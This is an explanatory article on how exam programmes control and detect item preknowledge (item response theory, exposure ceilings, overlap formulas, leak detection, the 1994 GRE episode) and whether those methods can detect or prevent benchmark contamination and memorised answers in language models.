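# Item exposure control and answer-copying statistics as tests for memorised benchmark answers in language models

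## What does it mean for a model to have memorised a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to score and compare language models. Each question and its scored answer form an item. Language models learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. A model can therefore answer an item correctly because the item was in its training data rather than because it can work out the answer.

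Exam programmes for people face a similar problem, called preknowledge, when candidates learn of items before the test. These programmes have developed ways to make this harder and to detect it afterwards. Whether the same methods can detect memorisation in a language model depends on what it means for a model to have memorised an item and on what evidence would show it.

### The SWE-bench Verified case

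A well-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released this coding benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its 500 items come from resolved issues in open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug description and the code from before the repair, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. The original programmer's repair is the reference solution.

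GPT-5.2 raised suspicion of memorisation by solving 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only" that the bug description does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter anyway in its written reasoning and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each item over 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the reference solution and change its approach after each reply. One judge model graded how much item-specific detail the three models revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had leaked hints in the strongest cases.

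The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest memorisation. Given only an item's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug description and the corrected code, including the new pattern for valid usernames. This is hard to explain unless the model had seen the item. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of a description, wrote the exact condition that the real fix added, though it put the condition a few lines too early. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code beneath it word for word, but the real fix deleted those lines. They were in the public code of Astropy, an astronomy library, before anyone fixed the bug, so a model could reproduce them without having seen the fix.

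OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. It did not report how many of the 500 items each model could reproduce, or estimate how many points of any score depended on them. It recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The reason was that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken, which is a different fault from contamination.

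### How items reach training data

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over about 46 terabytes of text, most of it from the web, and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the item as "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in a given collection. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web text up to 2022, 27.7% of the sampled items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were dirty. The highest figure, 40.1% for the reading test SQuAD, is for the reading passages, not the questions. Newer benchmarks start clean and gain dirty items over time. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had none in DCLM-baseline and about 2% in a web crawl from early 2025.

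Xu and colleagues also traced dirty items to the pages that contained them. Some benchmarks took their items from the web. For example, a mathematics site publishes the AIME 2024 competition problems with solutions. Other datasets and quizzes reuse benchmark items. Most of the matches for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, came from one later dataset that repeats its questions with deliberately wrong working. Blog posts and papers quote items as examples, and some items happen to match questions on unrelated study sites. In the DCLM collection, 82.6% of dirty items appeared with question and answer exactly as in the benchmark. In a crawl from January 2025, 58% did, and another 30.2% appeared without any answer, so a model could memorise only the question from those pages.

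For SWE-bench Verified, the same search found one dirty item out of 500 in the 2025 crawls. This result is compatible with the behaviour OpenAI recorded, because the search looked for exact matches to the bug descriptions in web pages, while many developers also train on the code repositories, which contain the repairs. A low match rate in a web crawl is therefore weak evidence that models were not trained on an item.

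Benchmark items may also enter training data through test runs. Anyone who runs a benchmark through a company's online service sends that company the items, and if the company later trains on its logs, the training data will include them even if they never appeared on a public page. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists contamination after deployment as a separate stage from pre-training and fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a finished model). How often companies train on logged benchmark items is an open question, since only they hold the logs.

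### Exposure, memorisation and inflation

Three claims often run together in discussions of contamination, and each needs its own evidence.

Training exposure is the presence of an item, or a close variant of it, in a model's training data. Contamination is training exposure of benchmark items, whether or not it changes the score. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes a verbatim copy from a paraphrase, from the item's source document without the question, and from later discussion of the benchmark.

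A model has memorised a benchmark item if it can produce the answer because the item was in its training data. Much of the literature uses a stricter test, which *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls discoverable memorisation: given the opening of a training text, the model must continue it word for word. This test is too narrow for benchmarks because a model can retain an answer without retaining the item's wording.

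Score inflation is the part of a score that is due to prior exposure and not to ability.

Exposure does not guarantee memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on text containing test items inserted a known number of times, up to 256. When the items were inserted only during the first quarter of training, the finished model, with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), showed no detectable memory of them, though the tests can miss some of what a model retains. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) showed benchmark items four times to a partly trained model, OLMo-7B, and its accuracy on those items rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about two points. Forgetting depends on how much fresh text follows.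 In a 774-million-parameter model trained on only about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, four repetitions still added 15 points to accuracy on the repeated items at the end of training.

A model can also memorise test items with little or no gain in its score. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, mixed labelled items from a sentiment test into the training text of BERT, an older model that learns by filling in masked words. They measured memorisation as the model's accuracy in filling in the labels of items it had seen, minus its accuracy on items it had not. They then fine-tuned the model for the task and measured the difference in task accuracy between seen and unseen items, which they call exploitation. In one configuration, memorisation was 15% and exploitation was below 1%. A change of format can also keep memorisation from raising the score. Wei and colleagues inserted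 items from WinoGrande, a test in which the model picks the word that fits a gap, into training data as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the model in the gap format instead, accuracy was lower the more copies the training data contained.

Remembering an answer also adds nothing to a model's score if the model can already solve the item. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) may contain an example. In one fine-tuning experiment, adding three copies of six benchmarks to the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model raised its average score by 10.8 points over a comparable clean run. Its score rose from 21.7% to 40% on the AIME 2025 competition problems but stayed at 77.5% on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition.

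A developer can also keep memorised items out of the reported score. Anthropic disclosed in a correction to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of grid puzzles. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that was not used in training. Training on the public puzzles may still have raised these scores, though it could not have done so through recall of their answers.

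Measuring how much exposure inflates a score requires knowing what the score would have been without it, which nobody can observe for a finished model. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ran an experiment that measured both scores. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four candidate values, and the right one depended on a private registry that could not be derived from the task. Singh trained pairs of adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model, so that one adapter saw the registry entries for half of the tasks and its partner saw the other half. This gave every task an exposed and an unexposed score. Unexposed accuracy was close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The size of the increase would not carry over to a commercial model, partly because Singh ran the adapters at less than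 half strength, but its direction is beyond doubt.

It is less clear whether score inflation survives a change of wording. It did in Singh's tasks. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (at most 344 million parameters) on many copies of a set of competition mathematics problems. The whole gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. The two setups probably taught the models different things. Singh's adapters learned to link a key to a value, and the key remained after rewording, whereas Schaeffer's models had to reproduce long solutions from the exact text that preceded them.

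Studies of finished models have to use substitutes for the missing comparison. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve current models only the answer options of medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The two best models reconstructed about one in four. Every model answered more accurately on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. An easy question with distinctive options is easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so that gap is not an estimate of inflation. Most correct answers were on questions the models could not reconstruct, which Nananukul and Kejriwal take as a sign that memory does not account for most of the score. The inference is reasonable but inconclusive, since a model may remember an answer and still fail to reconstruct the question from its options. Magar and Schwartz's experiments give some support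 for that concern, because exploitation was higher than measured memorisation when they inserted items early in training.

### Hypothesis tests and item response theory

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes two students who both score 92% on the same exam. The score alone can't distinguish them, so exam security analysts look at which items a person got right and estimate how likely that pattern would be for an honest test-taker.

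The null hypothesis is that the test-taker had no prior knowledge of the items. We calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if that hypothesis were true, and flag the test-taker if the probability falls below a limit set in advance. The false-positive rate is the probability of flagging a test-taker who had no prior knowledge, and power is the probability of flagging one who did.

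On a test of ten four-option items whose answers nobody can work out, like Singh's tasks, a test-taker without prior knowledge has a 1/4 chance of getting each item right. If the rule is to flag anyone with six or more right, the binomial distribution gives a false-positive rate of about 2%. The rule has a power of 85% against someone whose prior knowledge raises the chance to 0.7 per item, but only 17% against someone with patchier knowledge and a chance of 0.4. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a test-taker had no prior knowledge.

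If 50 of 1,000 test-takers have the stronger prior knowledge, the rule flags about 42 of them and about 19 of the other 950. Nearly a third of the flags are then false, so a flag does not mean a 98% probability of guilt.

Real exam items differ from these in that people can work them out, and able people do so more often. Item response theory (IRT) supplies the expected chances. It places test-takers and items on one scale, usually with the average ability at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The one-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

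P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker of ability 1 has a 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1.5, the same test-taker's chance on the same item becomes 0.82. The three-parameter model adds a floor c for guessing:

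P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options and c = 0.25, the chance is 0.86.

Memorisation produces correct answers that a test-taker's ability does not explain. For someone of ability 1, the three-parameter model with the same a and c gives a 0.39 chance of answering an item of difficulty 2 correctly, and a less than 1% chance of getting all five right on a set of five such items. Exposure also flattens the item's curve, because weak and strong test-takers who remember the answer both get it right. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models the same effect in AI benchmarks, with greater exposure lowering an item's discrimination.

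### Three kinds of tool and two obstacles

Exam programmes use three kinds of tool against preknowledge. They limit exposure by drawing tests from a large item bank and capping how often any one item appears. They plant seeded items, which are unscored and serve to reveal prior knowledge. They also test whether one person's response pattern is too improbable for that person's ability, or whether two sets of answers agree more often than independent work would explain. Wollack's omega, which measures this kind of agreement, uses the nominal response model, an extension of IRT that also assigns a probability to each wrong option. Machine-learning researchers have developed their own contamination tests, which use a model's outputs.

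The first obstacle to applying exam statistics to models is that models' errors are not independent. All twelve models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions. The weakest model missed about 35% of the questions. If all twelve had been that weak and their errors independent, the expected number of questions missed by all of them would be about 0.01. Much of the excess comes from some questions being harder than others, or from mistakes in the answer key. IRT can account for differences in difficulty, but not for what models share beyond that, such as training on the same web pages or on one another's outputs. The same unusual wrong answer from two exam candidates would suggest copying, but two models may give it because both learned from the same mistaken page.

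The other obstacle is that outsiders rarely know what a model trained on. An exam programme records which candidates saw which items and when, but Bordt and colleagues note that language models' training data are usually unknown, and Singh says the records for important models are often incomplete or inaccessible. Without complete records, an investigator cannot easily assemble the group of known clean models needed to check a false-positive rate. The Hubble models do come with a full record of their training text, but the largest trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

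## How do testing programmes stop items from becoming known?

An exam programme can limit preknowledge because its software selects the items each candidate sees and logs every session. An item's exposure rate is the share of sessions in which it appears. On a fixed test, including most AI benchmarks, every item appears in every session, so every exposure rate is 1. A programme that tests people all year cannot use a fixed test, because early candidates could pass the whole test on to later ones, so it draws each test from an item bank. Many such programmes use computerised adaptive tests, in which the software matches the items to the candidate as the test goes on.

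### Why adaptive tests overuse their best items

After each answer, the software re-estimates the candidate's ability θ and looks for the unused item that would sharpen the estimate most. The usual measure of this is Fisher information. For the two-parameter model, with P the chance of a correct answer and a the item's discrimination, it is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

P(1 − P) peaks at 1/4 when the item's difficulty equals the candidate's ability. At that point an item with a = 2 gives 1 unit of information, an item with a = 1 gives 0.25, and an item with a = 0.5 gives about 0.06. Because the formula squares a, software that always picks the most informative item keeps choosing the few items with the highest discrimination. Every candidate also starts from the same provisional ability, often the average, and so gets the same first item.

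Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 2,000 candidates who each took 20 items from a bank of 400. When items were selected only for information, more than half of the bank went unused. A programme that selects items this way has paid for items that nobody sees, and the items it uses most are the ones candidates are most likely to reveal to others.

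### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE) is an admissions test for graduate study in the United States, run by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In 1994 the test-preparation company Kaplan sent staff to take the new computerised version once each and remember what they could. *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that, by Kaplan's account, 20 employees collected 70% to 80% of the questions within a few weeks. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) gives the number of test-takers as 22.

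Kaplan showed its results to ETS and did not distribute the questions. ETS suspended the computerised test for a week in late December and promised to show each question to a smaller proportion of students. It also sued Kaplan, which agreed in 1998 to pay $150,000 and to stop memorising and reproducing ETS questions.

Court documents from the lawsuit, summarised in FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, help to explain how such a small group could recover so much. FairTest is an advocacy group that has long criticised ETS, but its account relies on statements and memos from ETS staff. ETS had used one item bank from November 1993 to September 1994 and a second for the next three months. Its president acknowledged that the tests the Kaplan staff took overlapped heavily. Before the launch, one ETS test designer had warned that no amount of exposure control could rule out an organised group memorising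 the items.

ETS's planned remedies included more item banks and hundreds of additional questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995). The benefit of extra questions depends on whether the software uses them.

### How exposure determines overlap

Test overlap is the share of items on one candidate's test that also appear on another's. *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate* (Chen, Ankenmann and Spray, 1999) showed that the average overlap across all pairs of tests can be calculated from the exposure rates alone, provided every test has the same length.

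Take a bank of n items and tests of k items. Each session shows k items, so the exposure rates r₁, r₂, … rₙ add up to k, and their mean r̄ is k/n however the software chooses. For two sessions drawn at random from a large number, the chance that both contain item i is rᵢ². The expected number of shared items is the sum of these squares, and dividing by k gives the mean overlap T:

T = (r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / k = S²/r̄ + r̄

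Here S² is the variance of the exposure rates. With only a few sessions, this formula overstates the overlap. The exact value for p sessions is (pT − 1)/(p − 1).

Chen and colleagues' example has ten items and four tests of five items each. The items appear 2, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0 times. Dividing these counts by four gives the exposure rates. Their squares add up to 3.25, so T = 3.25/5 = 0.65. The exact overlap rate is (4 × 0.65 − 1)/3, or 0.53. Counting by hand gives the same result, since the six possible pairs of tests share 16 items of a possible 30.

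The formula implies that overlap in a large programme can never fall below k/n. A limit of 15%, which the testing researcher Walter Way proposed for college admissions, therefore requires a bank at least 6.7 times as long as the test, and even that is enough only if every item appears equally often. Uneven use adds the S²/r̄ term, which can be much larger than k/n. In a simulation of 20-item tests from a bank of 360, the mean exposure rate was 0.056 and the variance without controls was 0.0138, which gives an overlap of 30%. Rules on content and a 20% ceiling on exposure cut the variance to 0.0023 and the overlap to just under 10%.

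A larger bank does little on its own. Chen and colleagues also report a 1998 simulation by Chang in which doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items, with no exposure control, reduced overlap only from 37% to 34%, because the software kept choosing the same kind of item. Adding ETS's hundreds of extra questions to the existing bank would probably have had a similarly small effect. By contrast, two candidates who draw from separate banks with no items in common have no overlap.

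### Four ways to spread exposure

The simplest remedy is randomesque selection, which Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989. At each step the software ranks the unused items by information, shows one at random from a fixed number of the best, say five, and then updates the ability estimate. This is easy to run, but it sets no ceiling on how often an item appears. An item that stays among the best five for four steps in a row has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, chance of being shown. *Conducting simulation studies for computerized adaptive testing using SimulCAT* (Han, 2018) includes an example in which one item still appeared in more than 2,700 of 5,000 sessions with a choice among the best five, while 164 of the 300 items never appeared.

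The Sympson-Hetter method, from 1985, does set a ceiling. It separates selecting an item from showing it:

P(shown) = P(shown | selected) × P(selected)

Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the software selects an item in 50% of sessions. The programme sets the chance of showing the item, once selected, to 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. Each time the software selects the item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item only if the number is 0.4 or less. Otherwise, it sets the item aside until the session ends and tries the next best one. The item therefore appears in 20% of all sessions.

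Those refusals make the calculation harder. The software now turns away the item above in 30% of all sessions. Suppose it selects a second item next in every one of those sessions, and already selected that item in another 15%. The second item's selection rate rises from 15%, which was under the ceiling, to 45%, so it needs a value of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44. Refusing the second item then raises the selection rates of further items. Programmes find the values by simulating thousands of sessions, adjusting the values and simulating again until the rates settle. According to Han, they should repeat the process after changing even a single item in the bank.

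Limiting how often popular items are used does not necessarily bring neglected ones into use. In *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*, neither randomesque selection nor Sympson-Hetter used more than about 52% of a large item bank.

Chang and Ying's a-stratification (1999) addresses the cause of the overuse. Highly discriminating items are informative only near their own difficulty. An item with discrimination a = 2 gives 1 unit of information about a candidate whose ability matches its difficulty, but only 0.07 about one who is two units away. An item with a = 1 gives 0.10 about that more distant candidate. Early in a test, the ability estimate may well be that far off, so the most discriminating items are partly wasted if used then. The method sorts the item bank into strata by discrimination. With 90 items and a nine-item test, for example, the software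 could take three items from the 30 least discriminating, then three from the middle 30, then three from the top 30, each time choosing the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate.

In Han's comparison, a-stratification kept every item's exposure rate under 20% without a set ceiling, but that result depends on a suitable item bank. Difficult items often discriminate better, so the layer of most discriminating items may have few easy ones for weaker candidates. A later version avoids this problem by grouping items by difficulty first and then dividing each group by discrimination. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides, 2007) adds that some items still appear too often when the bank is small relative to the test, which is why some researchers combine a-stratification with Sympson-Hetter.

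Item-ineligibility constraints, which van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002) introduced in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, move the lottery to before the session. For each item, the software first draws at random whether this candidate may see it at all. It then runs the adaptive test with the eligible items only. After the session it updates each item's chance of being eligible from the running counts. As long as the remaining items can satisfy the test's content rules, the update is

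new chance of eligibility = ceiling × (sessions in which the item was eligible) / (sessions that showed it)

with a maximum of 1. If an item was eligible in all of the first 1,000 sessions and appeared in 500, a 20% ceiling gives 0.2 × 1,000/500 = 0.4. If it appears too often, its chance falls, and if it drops below the ceiling, its chance rises again. When the content rules cannot be met without the ineligible items, the software lifts the restrictions for that candidate and corrects for the extra exposure later.

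The programme needs no simulations beforehand, and it can remove a leaked item without stopping the test. Van der Linden and Veldkamp tried the method on a simulated 50-item version of the Law School Admission Test, with an exposure ceiling of 25%. Without control, 38 items and reading passages exceeded the ceiling, with an average exposure rate of 70%. The method kept every item and passage to at most one percentage point above the ceiling, with negligible loss of precision. The rates had nearly settled after 1,000 candidates.

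None of these ceilings would stop an organised group. If 20 people take the test independently, the chance that at least one sees an item with a 20% exposure rate is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. At a rate of 5% it is 64%, and at 1% it is 18%. A ceiling of 20% mainly protects against a candidate who hears about the test from one or two friends. Protecting against a group the size of Kaplan's requires much lower rates, and therefore a much larger bank.

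### Control within ability levels

An item can have a low exposure rate overall but a high one among candidates of similar ability. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* describes a simulation in which a very difficult item appeared in 20% of sessions overall but in nearly all sessions at one ability level. Candidates who swap questions may well be classmates of similar ability, so the overall rate is a poor measure of their chance of being given an item they have heard about.

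Stocking and Lewis (1998), in *Controlling Item Exposure Conditional on Ability in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore control exposure separately at each ability level. Each item has a different value at each level for the chance that it is shown once selected, and the software uses the value that matches the candidate's current ability estimate.

Chang's simulation compared several methods on 30-item tests. "Early random choice", a forerunner of randomesque selection, picks the first item at random from the best five, the second from the best four and so on. From the fifth item onwards, it always picks the best one available.

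| Method | Highest exposure rate (360 items) | Mean overlap (360 items) | Largest overlap of any two tests (360 items) | Mean overlap (720 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 37.1% | 100% | 34.0% |
| Early random choice | 72.0% | 36.4% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 13.6% | 10.4% | 60% | 10.3% |
| Stocking and Lewis, by ability level | 10.3% | 8.9% | 33% | 5.9% |

The Sympson-Hetter method was set to limit item exposure to 10% here, but exposure exceeded that limit by a few percentage points. The method reduced the average overlap between candidates to about a tenth, yet some pairs still had 60% of their items in common. Controlling exposure by ability level nearly halved that figure and was the only method in the table that benefited much from the larger bank.

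The ceiling makes ability estimates less precise for the strongest and weakest candidates, because few items suit them and the software has to use others. Twenty items with a = 1 and difficulty 2 give a candidate of ability 2 a total of 5 units of information. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of that total, or 0.45. If the same candidate has to answer items of difficulty 0, the total drops to 2.1 and the standard error rises to 0.69. When Han's comparison applied a 20% ceiling within each of six ability groups, errors rose sharply for abilities below −1.5 and above 1.5, whichever selection criterion the software used. A bank with more very easy and very hard items would reduce the problem.

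The software also has to rely on estimated ability, which can be far from the true value early in a test. According to Georgiadou and colleagues, Stocking and Lewis later found that this mismatch kept them from reaching the exposure targets they had set for different ability levels. In *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* (2020), van der Linden and Choi adapted the ineligibility method to allow for uncertainty in the ability estimates.

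When a test runs until it reaches a set precision, exposure control can make it longer. Lim and Han (2025), in *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations*, simulated 50,000 candidates with a bank of 360 items. Selection by information alone left 35.6% of the bank unused, and a-stratification left 20.3%. Their most effective variant, which combined a-stratification with random choice from two non-overlapping sets of items, left only 5.0% unused. Average error was almost the same for all methods, but average test length rose from 33.7 items to between 41 and 43.

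### How programmes detect a leaked item

Some leaks show up in overall scores. CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters* reports that ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. GRE questions had been circulating on Chinese- and Korean-language websites, and ETS suspended the computerised test in all four places. By then the leak had affected many scores, so programmes also monitor individual items.

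Adaptive testing makes it fairly simple to notice when an item may have become known. The software gives an item mostly to candidates whose ability suits it, so the share who answer correctly should stay roughly constant. If the item goes to candidates for whom it is most informative, that share under the three-parameter model with guessing floor c is (1 + √(1 + 8c))/4, which is 50% when nobody can guess and about 68% when c = 0.25. If the share rises while the candidates are no more able than before, the item has become easier than its calibration predicts, and a leak is one possible reason.

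Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. They track the share of wrong answers to an item on each day t and fit the curve

πₜ = π₀ × (1 − exp(−exp(α + βt)))

where π₀ is the share of wrong answers before any leak. The method estimates π₀ from the responses and does not take it from the calibration. If β is zero the share stays flat, and if β is negative it falls towards zero, slowly or quickly. The test flags the item when the estimate of β is significantly below zero. The curve also gives an estimate of when the leak began, so the programme can rescore later candidates without that item.

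To test the method, Liu and colleagues simulated 500 candidates a day for 30 days. Each candidate took 40 items from a bank of 400, with a 20% exposure ceiling. In one scenario, 20 thieves each memorised ten items during the first four days. In the other, 20 ordinary candidates did the same at random times in the first 25 days. The share of candidates who knew a leaked answer then grew at one of seven speeds, reaching half in about 14 days at the slowest and half a day at the fastest.

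With organised theft, power was 94% at the slowest speed and about 99% or more at the others. With random leaks, power was at least 97% at the five fastest speeds but only 68% at the slowest, partly because some leaks began too close to the end of the month. False-positive rates ranged from 2% to 8%, against an intended 5%, and most of the false flags were for easy items.

After organised theft, the test took an average of 17 days to flag the slowest leaks and three to five days to flag the five fastest. By the time of the average flag, the chance that the next candidate already knew the answer was 58% for the slowest leak and nearly 100% for the fastest. This kind of monitoring limits the damage from a leak and helps to repair scores, but it does not protect candidates who sit the exam before the leak is flagged. Removing suspect answers when rescoring could also leave as few as 22 of a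 candidate's 40 items.

An earlier method by Zhang compares the share of correct answers in a moving window of recent responses with the share in the responses before that window. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, it wrongly flagged more than 70% of clean items at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. A much stricter threshold brought false flags below 2% for the slowest random leaks, but power fell to 37%. The comparison may favour the newer method, which Liu and colleagues designed for the gradual leaks they simulated.

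They then applied their test to about ten days of data from a working exam programme and flagged 32 of 2,905 items. At a true false-positive rate of 5%, the test would flag about 145 items even if none had leaked. The low count fits their conclusion that the programme was fairly secure, though they note that the real error rate over such a short period may differ from 5%. The low count also means that the flags do not establish that any item leaked. The share of wrong answers later rose again for eight of the flagged items.

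For these reasons, programmes treat a flag as a prompt for review. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) describes a method that monitors a whole item bank at once and, after each round of testing, calculates the probability that each item has changed. Test developers then review the flagged items and decide which to delete. Finding the candidates who benefited requires separate statistics.

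### Replacing items without a trial phase

A programme that retires items needs new ones, and it must estimate their difficulty and discrimination before an adaptive test can use them well. This usually takes a trial with hundreds of responses per item, which exposes the items before they count towards scores. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the Duolingo English Test that puts new items straight into the live test.

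S2A3 begins with a prediction of each new item's properties from features such as word frequency, and treats the prediction as a range of plausible values. At each step the software draws one set of values at random from every item's range and calculates the information r the item would then give. It shows item j with a probability proportional to

wⱼ × rⱼ^β

The weight wⱼ works like the Sympson-Hetter value, reducing the chance of selecting items that would otherwise appear too often. The exponent β sets how strongly selection favours informative items. If two items have equal weights and one gives twice as much information, it is twice as likely to appear at β = 1 and 16 times as likely at β = 4. At β = 0 both are equally likely. New items have wide ranges, so they occasionally draw high values and appear often enough for the programme to learn about them. Scoring averages over the same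 range, so an answer to a poorly known item counts for less.

In 100,000 simulated sessions, Sharpnack and colleagues aimed to show each item in less than 1% of sessions overall and less than 10% of sessions at any ability level. The highest overall rates were slightly above target, at 1.1% to 1.2%, and the highest rates within a level were 3.5% to 6.0%. Items were used about as evenly as if 300 of the 595 in the bank had appeared equally often and the rest not at all. Estimated abilities correlated with true abilities at 0.83 to 0.90, about the same as for a version of the software that ignored the uncertainty about items.

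These exposure rates are far below the 20% that many programmes accept, and would make a group of 20 memorisers much less effective. But the simulation included no leaked items, and learning an item's difficulty from live responses could make an early leak harder to notice. If candidates know the answer soon after the item's launch, the programme may record the item as easy, and monitoring for later changes would then start from the wrong baseline.

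## Would exposure control protect an AI benchmark?

Exposure control is based on the assumption that the risk to an item grows gradually with the number of people who see it. This is mostly untrue for language models. If someone publishes an item with its answer, every model later trained on web text may learn it, even if it never appeared in a test session. A developer that logs a single test run and trains on the log can pass the items to all its later models.

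Limiting exposure can still slow leakage through logs, as long as the items are otherwise secret.

### What a developer's logs collect

Suppose a benchmark has a secret bank of 1,000 items and draws 50 at random for each session. Each item's exposure rate is 5%, which would be low for an exam. If a developer's systems log 20 sessions, the developer has received 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of the bank. The same calculation applies to 20 people who take an exam to memorise it, but a log records the items word for word. Outsiders can quickly reach 20 sessions by testing several models at several settings.

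Keeping the logged share below 10% after 20 sessions would take a bank of about 9,500 items. It would cost less to keep a separate record of the items shown to each developer. If the benchmark's owner never shows a developer the same item twice, the 1,000 items last for 20 sessions. With random draws, about 62% of the items in the twentieth session would already be in the developer's logs.

Developers have had plenty of opportunity to collect items this way. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of benchmarking papers in which 42% may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, because the researchers used services that did not rule out training on users' inputs. OpenAI could have kept 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, but the survey did not measure how many it trained on.

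### ATLAS, an adaptive test for models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied an exam-style exposure control to language models in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Their system, ATLAS, draws on five public benchmarks, including GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference. They fitted the three-parameter IRT model to the recorded answers of several thousand models on the public Open LLM Leaderboard, and held out a tenth of the models for testing.

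ATLAS starts each model at ability 0 with the item whose difficulty is closest to 0. It then picks each later item at random from the five most informative (randomesque selection). It stops when the standard error falls to a set limit (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), but uses at least 30 items and at most 500. At the 0.1 limit, it used an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by an average of 0.157.

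Li and colleagues report average exposure rates below 12% on all five benchmarks and test overlap of about 11% to 24%. Average exposure over a whole bank must equal test length divided by bank size, which for HellaSwag is 41/5,600, or 0.7%, but the reported figure is 3.9%. The higher figure would fit if the average left out items that no model received, in which case ATLAS used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 items. The 11% overlap on HellaSwag also points to uneven use, since perfectly even use would give 0.7%. Every session opens with the same item, so that item has an exposure rate of 100%.

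Even if these rates were lower, they would measure only how often the software selected each item. ATLAS replayed answers that the models had already given to full public benchmarks, so an item that it selects in 4% of sessions may be in the training data of every model it tests. Li and colleagues argue that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation in long-term evaluation. That is plausible for a secret item bank, where a 41-item test gives the developer less than 1% of the items instead of all of them, but low exposure makes no difference for GSM8K, whose questions anyone can download.

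Memorisation may also have affected the item bank. An item that most of the calibration models have memorised looks easy, as an exam item does when it leaks early, and ATLAS discards any item that more than 95% of models answer correctly. Li and colleagues caution that the guessing floor c may partly reflect memorisation when the test-takers are language models.

### Private and semi-private items

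Benchmark makers who worry about contamination rely mainly on secrecy. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, divides its tasks into three sets under its current testing policy. Anyone can download the public tasks. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' online services, so the developers receive the tasks. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set, which ARC Prize uses for its prize competition. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks.

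ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to retain any data from its tests. It also limits the number of models it tests, partly to reduce exposure, and leaves web search off because a model's search queries could leak the tasks. One logged run could give a developer the whole semi-private set, so whether developers keep the agreements matters more than the number of runs.

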